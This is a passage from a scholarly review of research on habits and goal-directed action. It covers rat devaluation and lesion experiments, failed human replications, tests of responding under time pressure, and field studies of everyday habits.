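Perez and Dickinson link the earlier failures to the schedule, the rule that determines which presses bring food. The unsuccessful studies had all used interval schedules, on which food becomes available after a delay of varying length and the next press collects it. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule, on which every press has the same chance of bringing food. Picking blackberries from a long hedge is like a ratio schedule, since twice as much picking gives about twice as much fruit. Checking a letterbox is more like an interval schedule, since someone has to look to get any letters, but looking forty times a day brings no more than looking twice.

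If *B* is the number of presses per minute and *Y* is the number of rewards per minute, a ratio schedule gives *Y* = *nB*, where *n* is the chance that a press is rewarded. A widely accepted formula for interval schedules is *Y* = *B*/(*tB* + *a*), where *t* is the average interval in minutes and *a* depends on the conditions of the experiment. If one press in ten is rewarded on the ratio schedule, a rat that speeds up from 20 presses a minute to 40 doubles its rewards from 2 a minute to 4. On an interval schedule with *t* = 0.5 and *a* = 1, the same extra effort raises its rewards only from 1.82 a minute to 1.90, a gain of less than one reward every ten minutes.

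In 1985 Dickinson used this difference to explain how habits form. He proposed that an animal learns that its action produces a reward by experiencing the rates of pressing and reward rise and fall together. They do so on a ratio schedule, but hardly at all on an interval schedule once the animal is pressing briskly. The same idea can explain why long training produces habits. A rat that is still learning sometimes presses quickly and sometimes slowly or not at all, so its rate of reward varies too. After many sessions it presses at a steady rate, so it no longer has much experience of what pressing more or less would bring.

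Dickinson and colleagues had compared the schedules directly in 1983. Because rats on different schedules may also earn different amounts of food, the experimenters paired each rat on a ratio schedule with one on an interval schedule. In one comparison, both rats in a pair had the same chance of food per press. In another, both received food at the same rate per minute. Both times, devaluation reduced pressing only in the rats with ratio training. This happened in the second comparison even though the ratio-trained rats pressed faster than their partners for the same amount of food, so each of their presses was less likely to produce food.

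This is good evidence that neither the number of rewards nor the chance that a press will be rewarded can explain the difference between the schedules. It is weaker evidence for Dickinson's explanation of overtraining. Bouton points out that surprisingly few experiments have tested whether a falling correlation creates a habit after long practice. Experiments in his own laboratory suggest that something else matters too.

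In those experiments, rats could earn pellets only while a tone was on. They pressed 30 to 40 times a minute during the tone and at most 10 times a minute outside it. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewards, devaluation still reduced their pressing. Rats that can press freely throughout a session may form a habit after only about 360 rewards. So far this fits Dickinson's account, because a rat that presses during the tone and mostly rests in between still experiences pressing and food varying together.

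But with the 30-second tone, the rats earned food only about half the times it sounded. When Bouton's group made every tone bring at least one pellet, while keeping the total number of rewards equal, the rats formed a habit, even though pressing and food still came and went together with the tone. Bouton suggests that an animal pays less attention to what it is doing once the reward becomes predictable, and that habits develop when attention falls. However, when the experimenters used the arrival of the lever as the signal instead of a tone, rats formed habits whether or not every signal led to food.

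### Whether the rat knows that the reward has lost its worth

A goal-directed animal acts on its estimate of the reward's value, which may be out of date. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier experiments that showed this. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for sucrose solution in a single session and then received an injection that made them ill. Rats that tasted sucrose again before the extinction test pressed less, while those that did not pressed as much as rats that had fallen ill long after drinking it.

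The researchers concluded that the rats had to taste sucrose again after the illness, and feel disgust, to learn that it was now unpleasant. Balleine and colleagues call this incentive learning, meaning that an animal learns what a reward is worth through direct contact with it. Similarly, a person who fell ill some hours after eating oysters might order them again and discover only when the plate arrived that they now disgusted her. Her order would not show that she was acting out of habit.

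Hunger works in a similar way. Food pellets are worth less to a full rat, but it may keep pressing for them at its usual rate until it has eaten some while full and learned that they are less enjoyable in that state. In the standard illness procedure, experimenters usually pair the food with illness several times, so the rat tastes it again after the first bout. This makes ignorance of the food's lower value a less likely explanation of Adams's results, though it remains a serious possibility in experiments that use a single pairing or a change in hunger.

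Robert Rescorla found that rats did not always need to taste the food again. He trained rats to press a lever for one reward and pull a chain for another, then paired one of the rewards with illness once. The rats performed the action that had earned that reward less often, even though they had not tasted it since. Balleine and colleagues thought the results might differ because of how close an action was to the food. In their apparatus, unlike Rescorla's, rats had to push open a panel after pressing the lever. Devaluation reduced panel-pushing immediately, but it reduced lever pressing only after the rats had tasted the reward again.

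In 2005 they tested this by making thirsty rats perform two actions in order. Half had to press a lever and then pull a chain, and the others had to do the reverse. The sequence earned sucrose in only one session, during which the rats performed each action about six times a minute. They injected eight rats immediately after the session and eight others six hours later. The delayed injection left the sucrose as attractive as before. In an extinction test the next day, the immediate injection reduced the second action but not the first. In a second experiment, some rats tasted sucrose again before the test, and this reduced the first action.

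The rats' first action before that taste could have been mistaken for a habit, because its dependence on the value of sucrose appeared only once they had a chance to learn that value. Long training can make this mistake more likely. Overtrained rats have continued to press while full even after eating some pellets in that state, but they pressed less after more opportunity to eat pellets while full. Their initial resistance came from having eaten so many pellets while hungry, not from having pressed so many times. At least some insensitivity after extended training therefore reflects a firmly learned belief about what the food is worth.

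Delivering the devalued reward removes this doubt, but it also gives the rat a new experience of what pressing brings. When Balleine and colleagues let the two actions earn sucrose again, the rats that had been ill immediately after drinking it soon reduced both. The action that had persisted in the extinction test declined much like the other. Balleine and Dezfouli noted that overtrained pressing also declines quickly. In *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, Balleine argues that the experience returns control to the goal-directed process, citing evidence that the change is much slower when experimenters have damaged or switched off a brain region on which goal-directed action depends.

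### Evidence from brain lesions

Killcross and Coutureau (2003), in *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats*, tested whether goal-directed action and habit are separate processes by damaging one of two neighbouring regions near the front of rats' brains. Normal rats responded to a change in the reward's value after limited training but not after extended training. Rats with damage to the prelimbic region did not respond to the change after either amount of training, while rats with damage to the infralimbic region responded after both. This suggests that the two processes are separate, because damage to a single process should weaken or strengthen goal-directed action and habit together.

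Confusion or forgetfulness could explain why some brain damage made rats insensitive to the reward's devaluation, but not why infralimbic damage preserved a sensitivity that undamaged rats lose with practice. Something in the normal brain must prevent overtrained rats from adjusting their behaviour, and the infralimbic region seems to be involved.

Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, found a similar effect deeper in the brain, in the outer part of a structure that helps animals learn and select movements. They trained rats to press a lever for sucrose on interval schedules, then made some of them averse to sucrose by pairing it with illness. This reduced sucrose drinking by similar amounts in rats with and without damage to the dorsolateral striatum, but only the rats with damage also pressed less.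 In a second experiment, damage to the inner part of the same structure, the dorsomedial striatum, did not have this effect.

The rats in these experiments had the damage before training began, so they may never have formed a habit, or may have formed one they could not express. *Investigating habits* notes that lesions make it hard to distinguish learning a habit from carrying it out. Temporarily switching a region off can separate the two. Balleine reports that switching off the dorsolateral striatum appears to make habitual actions goal-directed immediately, while switching off the dorsomedial striatum makes goal-directed actions habitual. If so, an animal with a habit still knows what its action produces, and can use that knowledge again when the habit process stops interfering.

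This result also counts against Adams's suggestion that overtrained rats remember only that the reward is good. If a rat had lost its detailed expectation of the food, switching off part of its brain probably could not restore it. The result may not rule out a weaker version, in which the rat retains the details but normally does not use them.

Faure and colleagues (2005), in *Lesion to the nigrostriatal dopamine system disrupts stimulus-response habit formation*, trained each rat extensively on two tasks. A tone or a light signalled when to press a lever or pull a chain, and the two actions earned different foods. Normal rats kept pressing the lever when they had eaten their fill of the food it earned, but they pulled the chain less when they were full of the food it earned. In rats whose striatum had been depleted of dopamine, a chemical messenger, both actions remained goal-directed. Dopamine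 therefore seems to matter for forming habits, but so does the action itself. Perhaps a rat has to watch what it is doing to pull a hanging chain but not to press a fixed lever, though this experiment did not test that.

*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) combines several of these tests. The experimenters held the mice's heads still so that others could later record the same brain cells over many days. The mice learned to press levers for a flavoured drink. One group then trained for two days on an interval schedule averaging 30 seconds, and another trained for seven. In the devaluation test with two flavours, the two-day group pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for than after filling up on the other, while the seven-day group pressed about equally after either.

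The experimenters then reversed the effect of pressing. The drink now arrived every 20 seconds if the mouse left the lever alone, but each press restarted the wait. Mice with seven days of training pressed more than the others and received fewer drinks. They also pressed more the following day in a test without any drinks. When the experimenters used a drug-controlled receptor to reduce activity in the dorsolateral striatum, overtrained mice responded to both devaluation and the reversed rule. The agreement between the two tests is reassuring because a mistake about how desirable the drink was could not explain why mice kept pressing when pressing delayed it. They might have kept pressing because they had not noticed the new rule, but the effect of reducing activity in the striatum suggests that habit was at least part of the reason.

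### Experiments in which practice did not produce a habit

In 1985, Colwill and Rescorla challenged the idea that practice leads to habit. They gave rats a choice between actions that earned different foods and trained them extensively. The rats still performed an action less often when its food lost its value. In 1988 they went further and argued that the link between an action and its reward plays a larger part as training continues.

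One possible explanation is that having two foods keeps their differences in the rat's mind. Peter Holland found support for this in 2004, when rats trained to earn the same food with two actions did become insensitive to devaluation after long training. But Kosaki and Dickinson found in 2010 that having two foods was not enough. They gave one group of rats two levers that earned different foods on interval schedules. Another group had one lever that earned one food, while the other food arrived free at the same rate. Both groups trained extensively and received similar amounts of each food, but only the rats with a choice of levers stayed sensitive, even when just one lever was present during the test.

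Dickinson's account can explain this. A rat with two levers switches back and forth between them, so its rate of pressing each lever keeps changing, and so does its supply of each food. Klossek and colleagues noticed that rats might instead be paying closer attention to food they have earned than to free food. They therefore let preschool children earn two kinds of cartoon clip, and found sensitivity to devaluation in those who had two options on each trial but not in those who had one at a time.

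But rats given one option at a time do not always form habits. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025) trained rats for 15 sessions with two levers that appeared in turn, each earning a different food. Food became available every 15 seconds on average for one group, while for the other the average rose to 90 seconds after the first few sessions. The rats on the 15-second schedule became insensitive to devaluation, but the others remained goal-directed.

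The rats on the generous schedule had also eaten much more, so in a second experiment Hu and colleagues limited them to about as many rewards as the lean group had earned before, and gave the lean group about as many as the generous group had earned. Both groups now pressed less for the devalued food, so neither had formed a habit. In this procedure, a habit required both a high rate of reward and a large total.

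In 2020, Garr and colleagues had found what looks like the opposite pattern. After a moderate amount of training, their rats were sensitive to devaluation when food became available about every 15 seconds, but not when it became available about every 45 seconds. With more training, the rats on the 45-second schedule became sensitive too, so goal-directed control had apparently grown with practice. In 2021, Garr and colleagues also reported that rats remained goal-directed after extended training on ratio schedules.

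Hu and colleagues suggest that goal-directed control and habit both grow faster when rewards are frequent. If so, a rat on a generous schedule would soon learn what its action produces and then form a habit, while a rat on a lean schedule was still learning this. Garr and colleagues would then have tested their rats at an earlier stage of the same process than Hu and colleagues did in their first experiment. In a third experiment, in which both levers earned the same pellets, devaluation reduced pressing more on the lever with the generous schedule, but the rats still pressed that lever more than the other one. Both findings would be expected if goal-directed control and habit had each become stronger for that lever. The explanation is plausible, but it can fit almost any single result unless researchers specify in advance how fast each process grows, as formal models try to do.

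If this is right, insensitivity to devaluation early in training may have nothing to do with habit. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports that rats trained on an interval schedule were sensitive to devaluation after 16 sessions, but not after two or eight. After two sessions, a rat may not yet know what the lever does, or may not yet connect that knowledge with pressing. The usual interpretation of the test would still classify its pressing as a habit.

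The kind of animal may matter too. In *Male DAT Val559 Mice Exhibit Compulsive Behavior under Devalued Reward Conditions*, ordinary mice of one mixed strain responded to devaluation even on an interval schedule that had produced habits in another strain, though less strongly than on a ratio schedule. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports several failed attempts to produce habits in people through extra training. With so many exceptions, the number of times an animal has performed an action is a poor guide to whether the action is a habit. The schedule, the available choices and the predictability of reward seem to matter at least as much.

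### Whether the rats might value pressing itself

None of these experimenters set out to test whether a rat had come to value pressing for its own sake, and devaluing the food cannot reveal whether it has. The lesion studies do not settle the question either. They show that different brain regions support different kinds of control, but the dorsolateral striatum could in principle contain either a stimulus-response association or whatever makes pressing attractive. If rats liked levers but not chains, or the reverse, that would also explain the difference between the two.

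Some results still don't fit well with the idea that rats value pressing. If pressing became an end through its association with food, as Mill thought money did for misers, rats whose presses produced food equally often should come to value it about equally. The 1983 experiment matched the chance of food per press, but rats trained on a ratio schedule pressed less after devaluation, while their partners on the interval schedule did not. To explain this difference by how much rats value pressing, one would have to say that they come to value it only when extra effort brings little extra food, and it's hard to see why they would.

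Bouton's evidence on how habits break is also hard to reconcile with a lasting value. He reports that an overtrained action can become goal-directed again after an unexpected reward or a move to a different chamber. A rat that liked pressing should still like it after a surprise, and probably in another chamber too. The change of chamber is weaker evidence than the surprise, because some values depend on the setting. Popcorn, for example, may be worth eating only at the cinema.

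Rats also slow down when presses stop bringing food. If they pressed only because they valued pressing, the missing pellets should make no difference. They stop even sooner when pressing brings food that disgusts them, although they could press the lever without eating the pellet. Perhaps the smell of the food spoils the pleasure, or the rat values pressing only a little, but a value that disappears in both situations would not explain much of its behaviour. A stimulus-response association that weakens without reward can account for the slowing, and Balleine's view that bad consequences restore goal-directed control can account for the faster decline.

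Giving something up for an activity is usually a sign of valuing it, but the mice that kept pressing when it lost them drinks may not have understood that they were giving anything up. To test whether a rat wants to press, one could train it until devaluation no longer affects its pressing, stop all food deliveries, and then put the lever behind a heavy door that the rat has to push open. A second door of the same weight would lead to an identical space without a lever. If the rat kept choosing the door to the lever, and did so more often than a rat that had received its food free, that would suggest it wanted to press. The experimenter would have to train the rats on the doors with no food behind either, because otherwise pushing the door could become another habit.

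## Experiments and everyday studies with people

Long practice can make a rat's lever pressing insensitive to the value of its food, and for years only one published experiment had shown the same effect in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 volunteers in a brain scanner to press keys for M&Ms and Fritos. Sixteen trained for one day and fifteen for three. An abstract pattern on the screen signalled which key would work and which snack it would earn. The snacks came on an interval schedule, which favours habits in rats. After training, each person ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant, then pressed the keys again in an extinction test. People trained for one day pressed less for the snack they were tired of, while those trained for three days kept pressing for it.

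People, unlike rats, can tell an experimenter how much they want a snack and what they think pressing a key does. Their answers matter in the studies below because some people who seemed to have a habit still wanted the reward, or still believed that pressing the key would produce it.

### Attempts to repeat the result

In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, Sanne de Wit and colleagues report five attempts to turn an action into a habit through practice. In the first, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised twice with each warning signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, so it could no longer be shocked. The share of signals that students responded to fell by 74 percentage points for the disconnected wrist and by 2 for the other, and extra practice made no reliable difference.

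The second attempt used unpleasant noises instead of shocks. People who had practised 96 times with each signal, over two days, adjusted as well as people who had practised four times. In the third attempt, 43 people learned which key to press for each of several pictures to win coins. They saw some pictures 32 times and others 160 times. A "stock market crash" then made some coins cost points. The pictures now appeared for only a second, and people had to avoid responding when a picture signalled one of those coins. They slipped no more often with the pictures they had seen 160 times than with those they had seen 32 times.

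The last two attempts followed Tricomi's procedure closely, though outside a scanner. In New York, the one-day group made 1,897 presses on average and the three-day group 8,642. After people ate their fill of one snack, their pressing for it fell relative to their pressing for the other snack, by 0.66 presses a second in the one-day group and 0.84 in the three-day group. In Amsterdam the figures were 1.41 and 1.39. Both groups were responding to what they now wanted, and more than four times as much practice had not weakened that response. However, the three-day group in Amsterdam agreed more strongly that they pressed "without having to consciously remember to". An action can apparently come to feel more automatic while still depending on whether the person wants its outcome.

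De Wit and colleagues noticed a difference in instructions that might explain the original result. Tricomi's participants heard at the start of their first day that they did not have to keep pressing if they wanted no more of a snack. The one-day group took the test that same day, but the three-day group took it two days later, when the instruction was no longer fresh. In the repeat experiments, everyone heard the instruction every day. De Wit's group suspect that this small difference did not matter, but it may have affected the result of an experiment with only 31 people.

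Tricomi also co-authored a later, larger attempt, *Determining the effects of training duration* (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022), in which four laboratories ran the snack experiment with more than 300 people and registered their analysis in advance. The amount of training did not reliably change how people responded to devaluation at any site. When the researchers combined their data with the earlier studies, the effect of devaluation was 0.54 standard units after moderate training and 0.41 after extensive training. Habit theory predicts a difference in this direction, but this one could easily have arisen by chance.

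One remaining possibility was the scanner, which is noisy and may put people under stress. Rani Gera and colleagues (2023) therefore repeated the experiment in a scanner, and extra training again had no effect. The problem does not seem limited to experiments with snacks. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* reports that five times as many training trials did not make people's avoidance responses more habitual, though all the training took place in one session.

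### People who kept responding

A large group of people did not seem to adjust at all, but the averages concealed this. To find them, Pool and Gera scored each participant by taking the change in pressing for the reward that kept its value and subtracting the change in pressing for the devalued one. Suppose a woman presses three times a second for each reward during training. In the test, she still presses three times a second for the valued reward but only once a second for the devalued one. The changes are 0 and −2, so her score is 2. Someone who ignores the devaluation would score about 0.

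A statistical method for finding hidden groups divided the participants into two clusters. Most people, whether they had trained for one day or three, belonged to the cluster with scores near zero. Pool and Gera concluded that the task produces habits so quickly that many people already have one after a single day, which would explain why longer training made no difference.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues find it implausible that one session is enough to form a habit at full strength, because people would then acquire rigid habits in situations that might change the next day, and habits would hardly depend on repetition. Their argument rests partly on an assumption about what habits are. The one-day group in New York also had a lot of practice, pressing nearly 2,000 times, while 500 rewarded presses were enough to form a habit in the classic rat experiment. Quick habit formation therefore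 can't be ruled out without evidence.

Their own explanation is that the devaluation had failed, because people could still want the snack for later and did not have to eat what they earned in the test. To remove these motives, they ran the task with money. They tested 123 students and analysed the results of 107, after excluding those who had not learned which pattern went with which reward. Participants pressed keys to earn pictures of diamonds and gold bars, which both added to a payment of up to €15. Fifty-five people completed two blocks of training on one day, and 52 completed twelve blocks over three days. Then a message announced a crisis and said that gold would now reduce their money. Participants rated how pleasant they found each reward and took an extinction test with no time pressure.

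Extra training again failed to make people less sensitive to devaluation. The cluster analysis found two groups, which the experimenters had not predicted, but this time 71 people fell into the sensitive cluster and 36 into the other. Even those 36 mostly pressed less for gold than for diamonds. People with three days of training were less likely to be in the less sensitive cluster (12 of 52) than people with one day (24 of 55). If continuing to press after devaluation were a sign of habit, this would mean that practice had made people less habitual. More probably, people who had spent longer on the task were less confused by the announcement.

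The ratings support that reading. People whose ratings of gold and diamonds differed less after the announcement also changed their pressing less (a correlation of 0.32). The same team then reanalyzed the two snack experiments and found weaker correlations, 0.20 in Pool's data and 0.28 in Gera's, between how much eating a snack reduced someone's liking for it and how much that person cut back. A fall in general hunger did not predict how much people cut back.

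These correlations are good evidence that failed devaluation produced some of the apparent habits, but they do not show that it produced all of them. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between people, and one of 0.20 for about a twenty-fifth. A single rating is a crude measure, so the true connection may be stronger. Some people may also have liked the snack less, known it, and pressed anyway.

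The clusters can also mislabel people. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found that the analysis had labelled some people insensitive even though they never pressed for gold during the test. These people had pressed very little during training, so their pressing could not fall by much. Someone who goes from one press every ten seconds to none scores only 0.1.

A defender of the quick-habit view could reply that telling people they will lose money makes them think more than a full stomach does, so the money experiment may have suppressed habits that the snack experiments revealed. Vázquez-Millán's team answer that the tasks that have detected effects of extra training also devalued outcomes by instruction. That is true, but those tasks put people under time pressure and the team's did not. The team also had no comparison group that used snacks, so they cannot be sure which change explains the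 different result. Still, in all three sets of data, the people who adjusted least tended to be those who least disliked the outcome, which the quick-habit view gives no reason to expect.

Other results that once looked like habits face the same difficulty. A well-known experiment found that people under stress kept working for a food after eating their fill of it. When other researchers made the food taste unpleasant, both stressed and relaxed people rejected it. Smokers who had just smoked as much as they wanted kept working for cigarettes, but they knew they would want one later. Pool and colleagues had reported that anxious people formed habits sooner, but the money experiment found no such connection.

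### When responding makes things worse

Contingency degradation changes what a response brings about. It avoids some of the problems with devaluation, because a person who is unsure what a snack is worth to her may still notice that a key has stopped working. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that used this method, with 50, 57 and 147 students.

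The students saw a shape on the screen and could press a key once a second for coins. Over three days of training, each student practised with one shape about four times as much as with another. During training, each second with a press had a 60% chance of bringing coins, and seconds without a press brought none. In the test, a press still had a 60% chance, but not pressing had a 90% chance, so pressing was now the worse choice. Over a two-minute block, pressing every second would bring 72 rewards on average, and never pressing would bring 108.

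In the first experiment, students pressed in about 90% of the seconds during training and in fewer than 40% during the test. They cut back as much for the shape they had practised most as for the other one. The results from each student's first test block hinted at a practice effect, but the hint disappeared when the experimenters repeated the experiment with 147 people. In the second experiment, students pressed in over 60% of the seconds during the test, again equally for both shapes. The test was the first reversal these students had met, whereas people in the other two experiments had met one on the first day with a third shape. Experiencing one reversal probably made the next easier to notice.

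After each block, the students rated how far pressing had produced or prevented the coins. Those who kept pressing in the test tended to still think that pressing worked. Their choice was reasonable but based on a false belief, like that of a man who keeps pressing the button at a pedestrian crossing because nobody has told him that the lights now run on a timer.

Molinero and colleagues also question how earlier studies interpreted persistence. One study had found that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder pressed more than others after pressing became less useful. But they did so mainly when a press still slightly raised the chance of reward. Pressing also had no penalty, so anyone who wanted as many rewards as possible should have kept pressing.

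De Wit's group raise a related doubt about the disorder. In an avoidance task, patients kept responding to a harmless signal more than other people did, but only after extra training, which looked like fast habit formation. In a different task, patients' failures were associated with poor knowledge of which response produced which outcome, not with how well they had learned which response went with which signal. Brain scans also pointed to a region that supports goal-directed action. Patients may have formed the same habits as everyone else but been less able to override them, and a devaluation test cannot distinguish this from having stronger habits.

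### Habits under time pressure

If healthy people form habits in these experiments but override them, a test has to measure their responses before they have time to override the habit. In 2019 Robert Hardwick and colleagues published a method that does this. People first learn which of four keys goes with each of four symbols. Some practise for a single session and others for days. The experimenters then swap the keys for two of the symbols, and people learn the new arrangement.

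In the test, people hear four evenly spaced tones and must press a key exactly on the fourth. If the symbol appears a second before that tone, they have time to work out the new key, but if it appears only 400 milliseconds before, they have to press whatever they have prepared. Without the tones, a careful person could wait until she was sure, and the experimenters would see only a slow response.

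When people had about 300 to 600 milliseconds to respond, those who had practiced for days pressed the old key more often than those who had practiced little. With more time, the difference disappeared. The extra errors can't be random, since random errors would fall on the other wrong keys as well. They also can't come from ignorance of the new arrangement, since the same people got it right when they had longer. Other laboratories have since also found that people make such errors mainly when they have little time. Training for several weeks instead of a few days did not greatly increase the errors.

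Swapping keys differs from devaluing a reward because people still want the same things. Rafei and colleagues therefore compared the two kinds of test after identical training. Participants played a character called Sam, who liked meeting people and being in nature. Four coloured buildings stood for organisations that could provide one or the other, and Sam had to contact each by phone or by bicycle. A correct choice earned 20 points and a picture of a face or a landscape. Each participant made 1,440 choices over six days.

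On the seventh day, 28 people learned that two of the organisations now wanted Sam to contact them in a different way. The other 29 learned that Sam was now bored with faces, or with landscapes, and that they should not respond to the buildings that led to them. Both groups had to respond on the last of three tones and had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare.

The first group behaved as Hardwick's participants had. With less than half a second to prepare, they were right 89% of the time for the organisations that had not changed and 64% for those that had. Their use of the old method fell by 19 percentage points when they had slightly longer and by 28 when they had over a second.

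The second group, by contrast, withheld about 83% of responses to the buildings that led to the unwanted outcome, even when they had the least time. With more time, they responded to these buildings slightly more often. Most of that increase came from two people who seemed to be doing the opposite of what they had been told, but leaving them out did not produce a decrease.

Rafei's group also calculated an index of habit that compares responses for wanted and unwanted outcomes, to allow for people's general reluctance to respond in a hurry. The index fell with more time, though much less than the equivalent index for the first group. But since responses for the unwanted outcome did not become rarer, the fall must have come from people responding more reliably for the outcome they still wanted. That improvement is hard to see as people gaining control over a habit.

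Some of the difference may arise because people had to withhold a response after the devaluation but make a different one after the change of method. A person who is unsure can avoid slips by withholding every response, without considering the outcomes. Yue Du and Adrian Haith tested this directly and found that, after people had practiced for one day, signs of habit were much stronger when they had to switch responses than when they had to withhold one. Practice affected withholding only when the experiment used associations that people already knew before it began, such as A with 1 and B with 2.

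Forgetting may also have contributed to the errors. Rafei's participants could name the outcome for 93% of buildings in the first session but only 79% in the last, before a refresher. Participants who remembered fewer outcomes also distinguished less between wanted and unwanted ones. They might have been pursuing points all along and paying little attention to the pictures, in which case this would be another experiment that devalued the wrong thing. Or forgetting the outcome may be part of how a habit forms. Because everyone had the same amount of training, the experiment cannot show which explanation is right, or how far practice caused the errors in either group.

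In *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching* (Michiels, Man and colleagues, 2026), people fed cookies to one of two aliens. The right alien paid 100 points in gold or diamonds, and the wrong one paid a coin worth 5. The experimenters then devalued gold by announcing that it was worth nothing, so the best choice for some cookies became the alien that people had learned to avoid. People had seen some cookies three and a half times as often as others during training. When they had to switch aliens, their accuracy dropped more and their responses slowed more for these cookies than for the others.

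This comes closer to a habit in the sense of a response that continues after its outcome has lost its value. But people started out faster and more accurate with the familiar cookies, so their performance would drop more with those even if it fell to the same level for all the cookies. The larger drop is therefore weaker evidence of a habit than it would be if people had also been slower in absolute terms with the familiar cookies.

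Oh and Collins (2025), in *Computational insights from a novel habit induction protocol*, found an effect of practice within a single session. People guided a coloured figure through a maze, learning one set of keys for an orange figure and a slightly different set for a blue one. They practised with orange either 200 or 600 times before starting on blue. In the test, the figure's colour appeared only at the start of each attempt, so people had to remember it. They then had three seconds to press as many correct keys as they could. Between half a second and one second into that window, the group with more practice was more biased toward the orange keys. By the last half second, the groups no longer differed reliably.

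Most of that difference came from people who were less likely to press a blue key when the figure was orange. They were only slightly more likely to press an orange key when it was blue, an increase that could have been chance. Practice protected the old responses from interference more clearly than it made them intrude. Oh and Collins also excluded 70 of 143 people for inattention, misunderstanding the task or pressing keys indiscriminately, so the result may not hold for people in general. Oh and Collins suggest that habits may be well-practised sets of responses that a person uses for a purpose.

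### Whether the measures agree

These tests are all supposed to measure the same tendency, so people who score high on one should usually score high on the others. Nebe and colleagues checked this with six tasks over a week, including the original snack task, a contingency test, a devaluation task under time pressure and a task that measures model-free learning, which relies on past reward. They also asked participants about their habits in daily life. They found no evidence that the tasks measured a common tendency, and no connection between any of the tasks and the habits people reported.

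Unreliable tests could produce this result, because two noisy measures will not agree even when they measure the same thing. But Rafei and colleagues cite a more recent comparison in which the key-swapping and devaluation tests each gave consistent results for the same person but did not agree with each other. This suggests that a person can be quick to fall back on an old key without being slow to give up an unwanted reward. If so, a single task is little basis for describing someone as habitual in general.

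Nebe's team also designed two of the six tasks to separate repetition from reward. In ordinary life people tend to repeat what is rewarded, so the two are hard to tell apart. In one task, the experimenters varied how often people chose an option independently of how much it was worth. In the other, they told people what to choose and gave no rewards. In later tests, people behaved more habitually with options they had chosen more often, so repetition had an effect that did not depend on reward. This effect had little relation to the measures based on value, which would make sense if those measures mostly reflect how well people track what they want.

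Laboratory slips may have some connection with everyday behavior. Linnebank, Kindt and de Wit (2018) used covers on people's keys to study an everyday habit and compared it with performance on a laboratory devaluation test. According to Nebe and colleagues, who describe what appears to be this study, people who made more slips in the laboratory also paid less attention while carrying out the everyday habit. But they made no more mistakes in it than others did, and it took them no more or less time and effort. Reduced attention is the result one would most expect from habit, but general inattentiveness could also explain it, because inattentive people would do badly on a laboratory test whether or not they had formed habits.

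### Habits in daily life

Three days in a laboratory may be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days (range 18 to 254) to form a new one. Everyday habits have had much longer to develop, but researchers cannot control what else keeps them going.

In the stale popcorn study, described in *The Pull of the Past* (2011), David Neal and colleagues tried to get round this by running an experiment in a cinema. Regular popcorn eaters there ate as much when the popcorn was stale as when it was fresh, and how much they liked it made little difference to how much they ate. People with the same habit who watched videos in a meeting room ate less if the popcorn was stale. These results fit a response triggered by the cinema, but they also fit De Houwer's suggestion that popcorn completes a visit to the cinema, since people in a meeting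 room have no such visit to complete.

A second experiment is harder to explain that way. Neal and colleagues asked some cinema-goers to eat with the hand they did not normally use. In this group, even people with a strong popcorn habit ate less when the popcorn was stale. Switching hands does not make a film feel more complete without popcorn, and someone who valued eating it at the cinema for its own sake could have gone on doing so. If the awkwardness had made eating too much trouble, it should have put people off fresh popcorn as well. More likely, the unfamiliar movement interrupted a routine and made people notice what they were eating. A critic could still say that a small pleasure can outweigh either a bad taste or the awkwardness of using the other hand, but not both.

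Moving house or changing university disrupts many cues at once. Wendy Wood, Leona Tam and Melissa Guerrero Witt (2005), in *Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits*, followed students who transferred to a new university and asked them about exercising, reading a newspaper and watching television. Habits persisted when the relevant part of the setting stayed the same, for instance when a student who used to read the paper with other people still did so. They tended to lapse when it changed, and in some cases the students' behaviour then followed their current intentions more closely.

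If the students had valued these activities as strongly as their old routines implied, we would expect them to have continued after moving. Someone who loves running, for example, finds somewhere to run in a new town. But a move changes more than cues. The gym may be further away, a new flatmate may hate the television, and the student may have other things to do. The students also weren't randomly assigned to transfer. The connection with intentions is more informative than the lapse itself. If moving had only put obstacles in the way, intentions should have predicted behavior less well, since fewer students could have acted on them.

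### Whether habits serve goals

These experiments give some support to Kruglanski and Szumowska's claim that habitual behaviour is goal-driven. On their view, practice makes a behaviour a familiar and reliable way of reaching a goal, so a person can carry it out with little thought. When a behaviour seems to persist for no purpose, they think researchers should look for an overlooked goal or a belief that the person has not yet revised. In the snack and coin experiments, people who kept pressing often still liked the snack or still thought that pressing worked.

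Wood, Mazar and Neal hold that habits and goals are separate systems that interact. Goals lead people to repeat an action until it becomes a habit, and can later stop the habit from running. In between, a familiar situation triggers the response whether or not it serves a goal. On this view, too, a person with plenty of time and a clear instruction should usually do what she wants, so the many failed attempts to produce habits are weaker evidence against it than they seem. But for the same reason, Wood, Mazar and Neal cannot count people who kept pressing the key in those experiments as evidence for habit unless they first show that those people no longer wanted the reward and knew what the key did.

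Errors under time pressure are the strongest laboratory evidence for treating habits as a third category. A person who presses the old key when responding at 400 milliseconds, but the new one at a full second, knows the new rule and wants to follow it, yet briefly prepares the old response even though no current goal favours it. More practice with the old key makes this error more likely.

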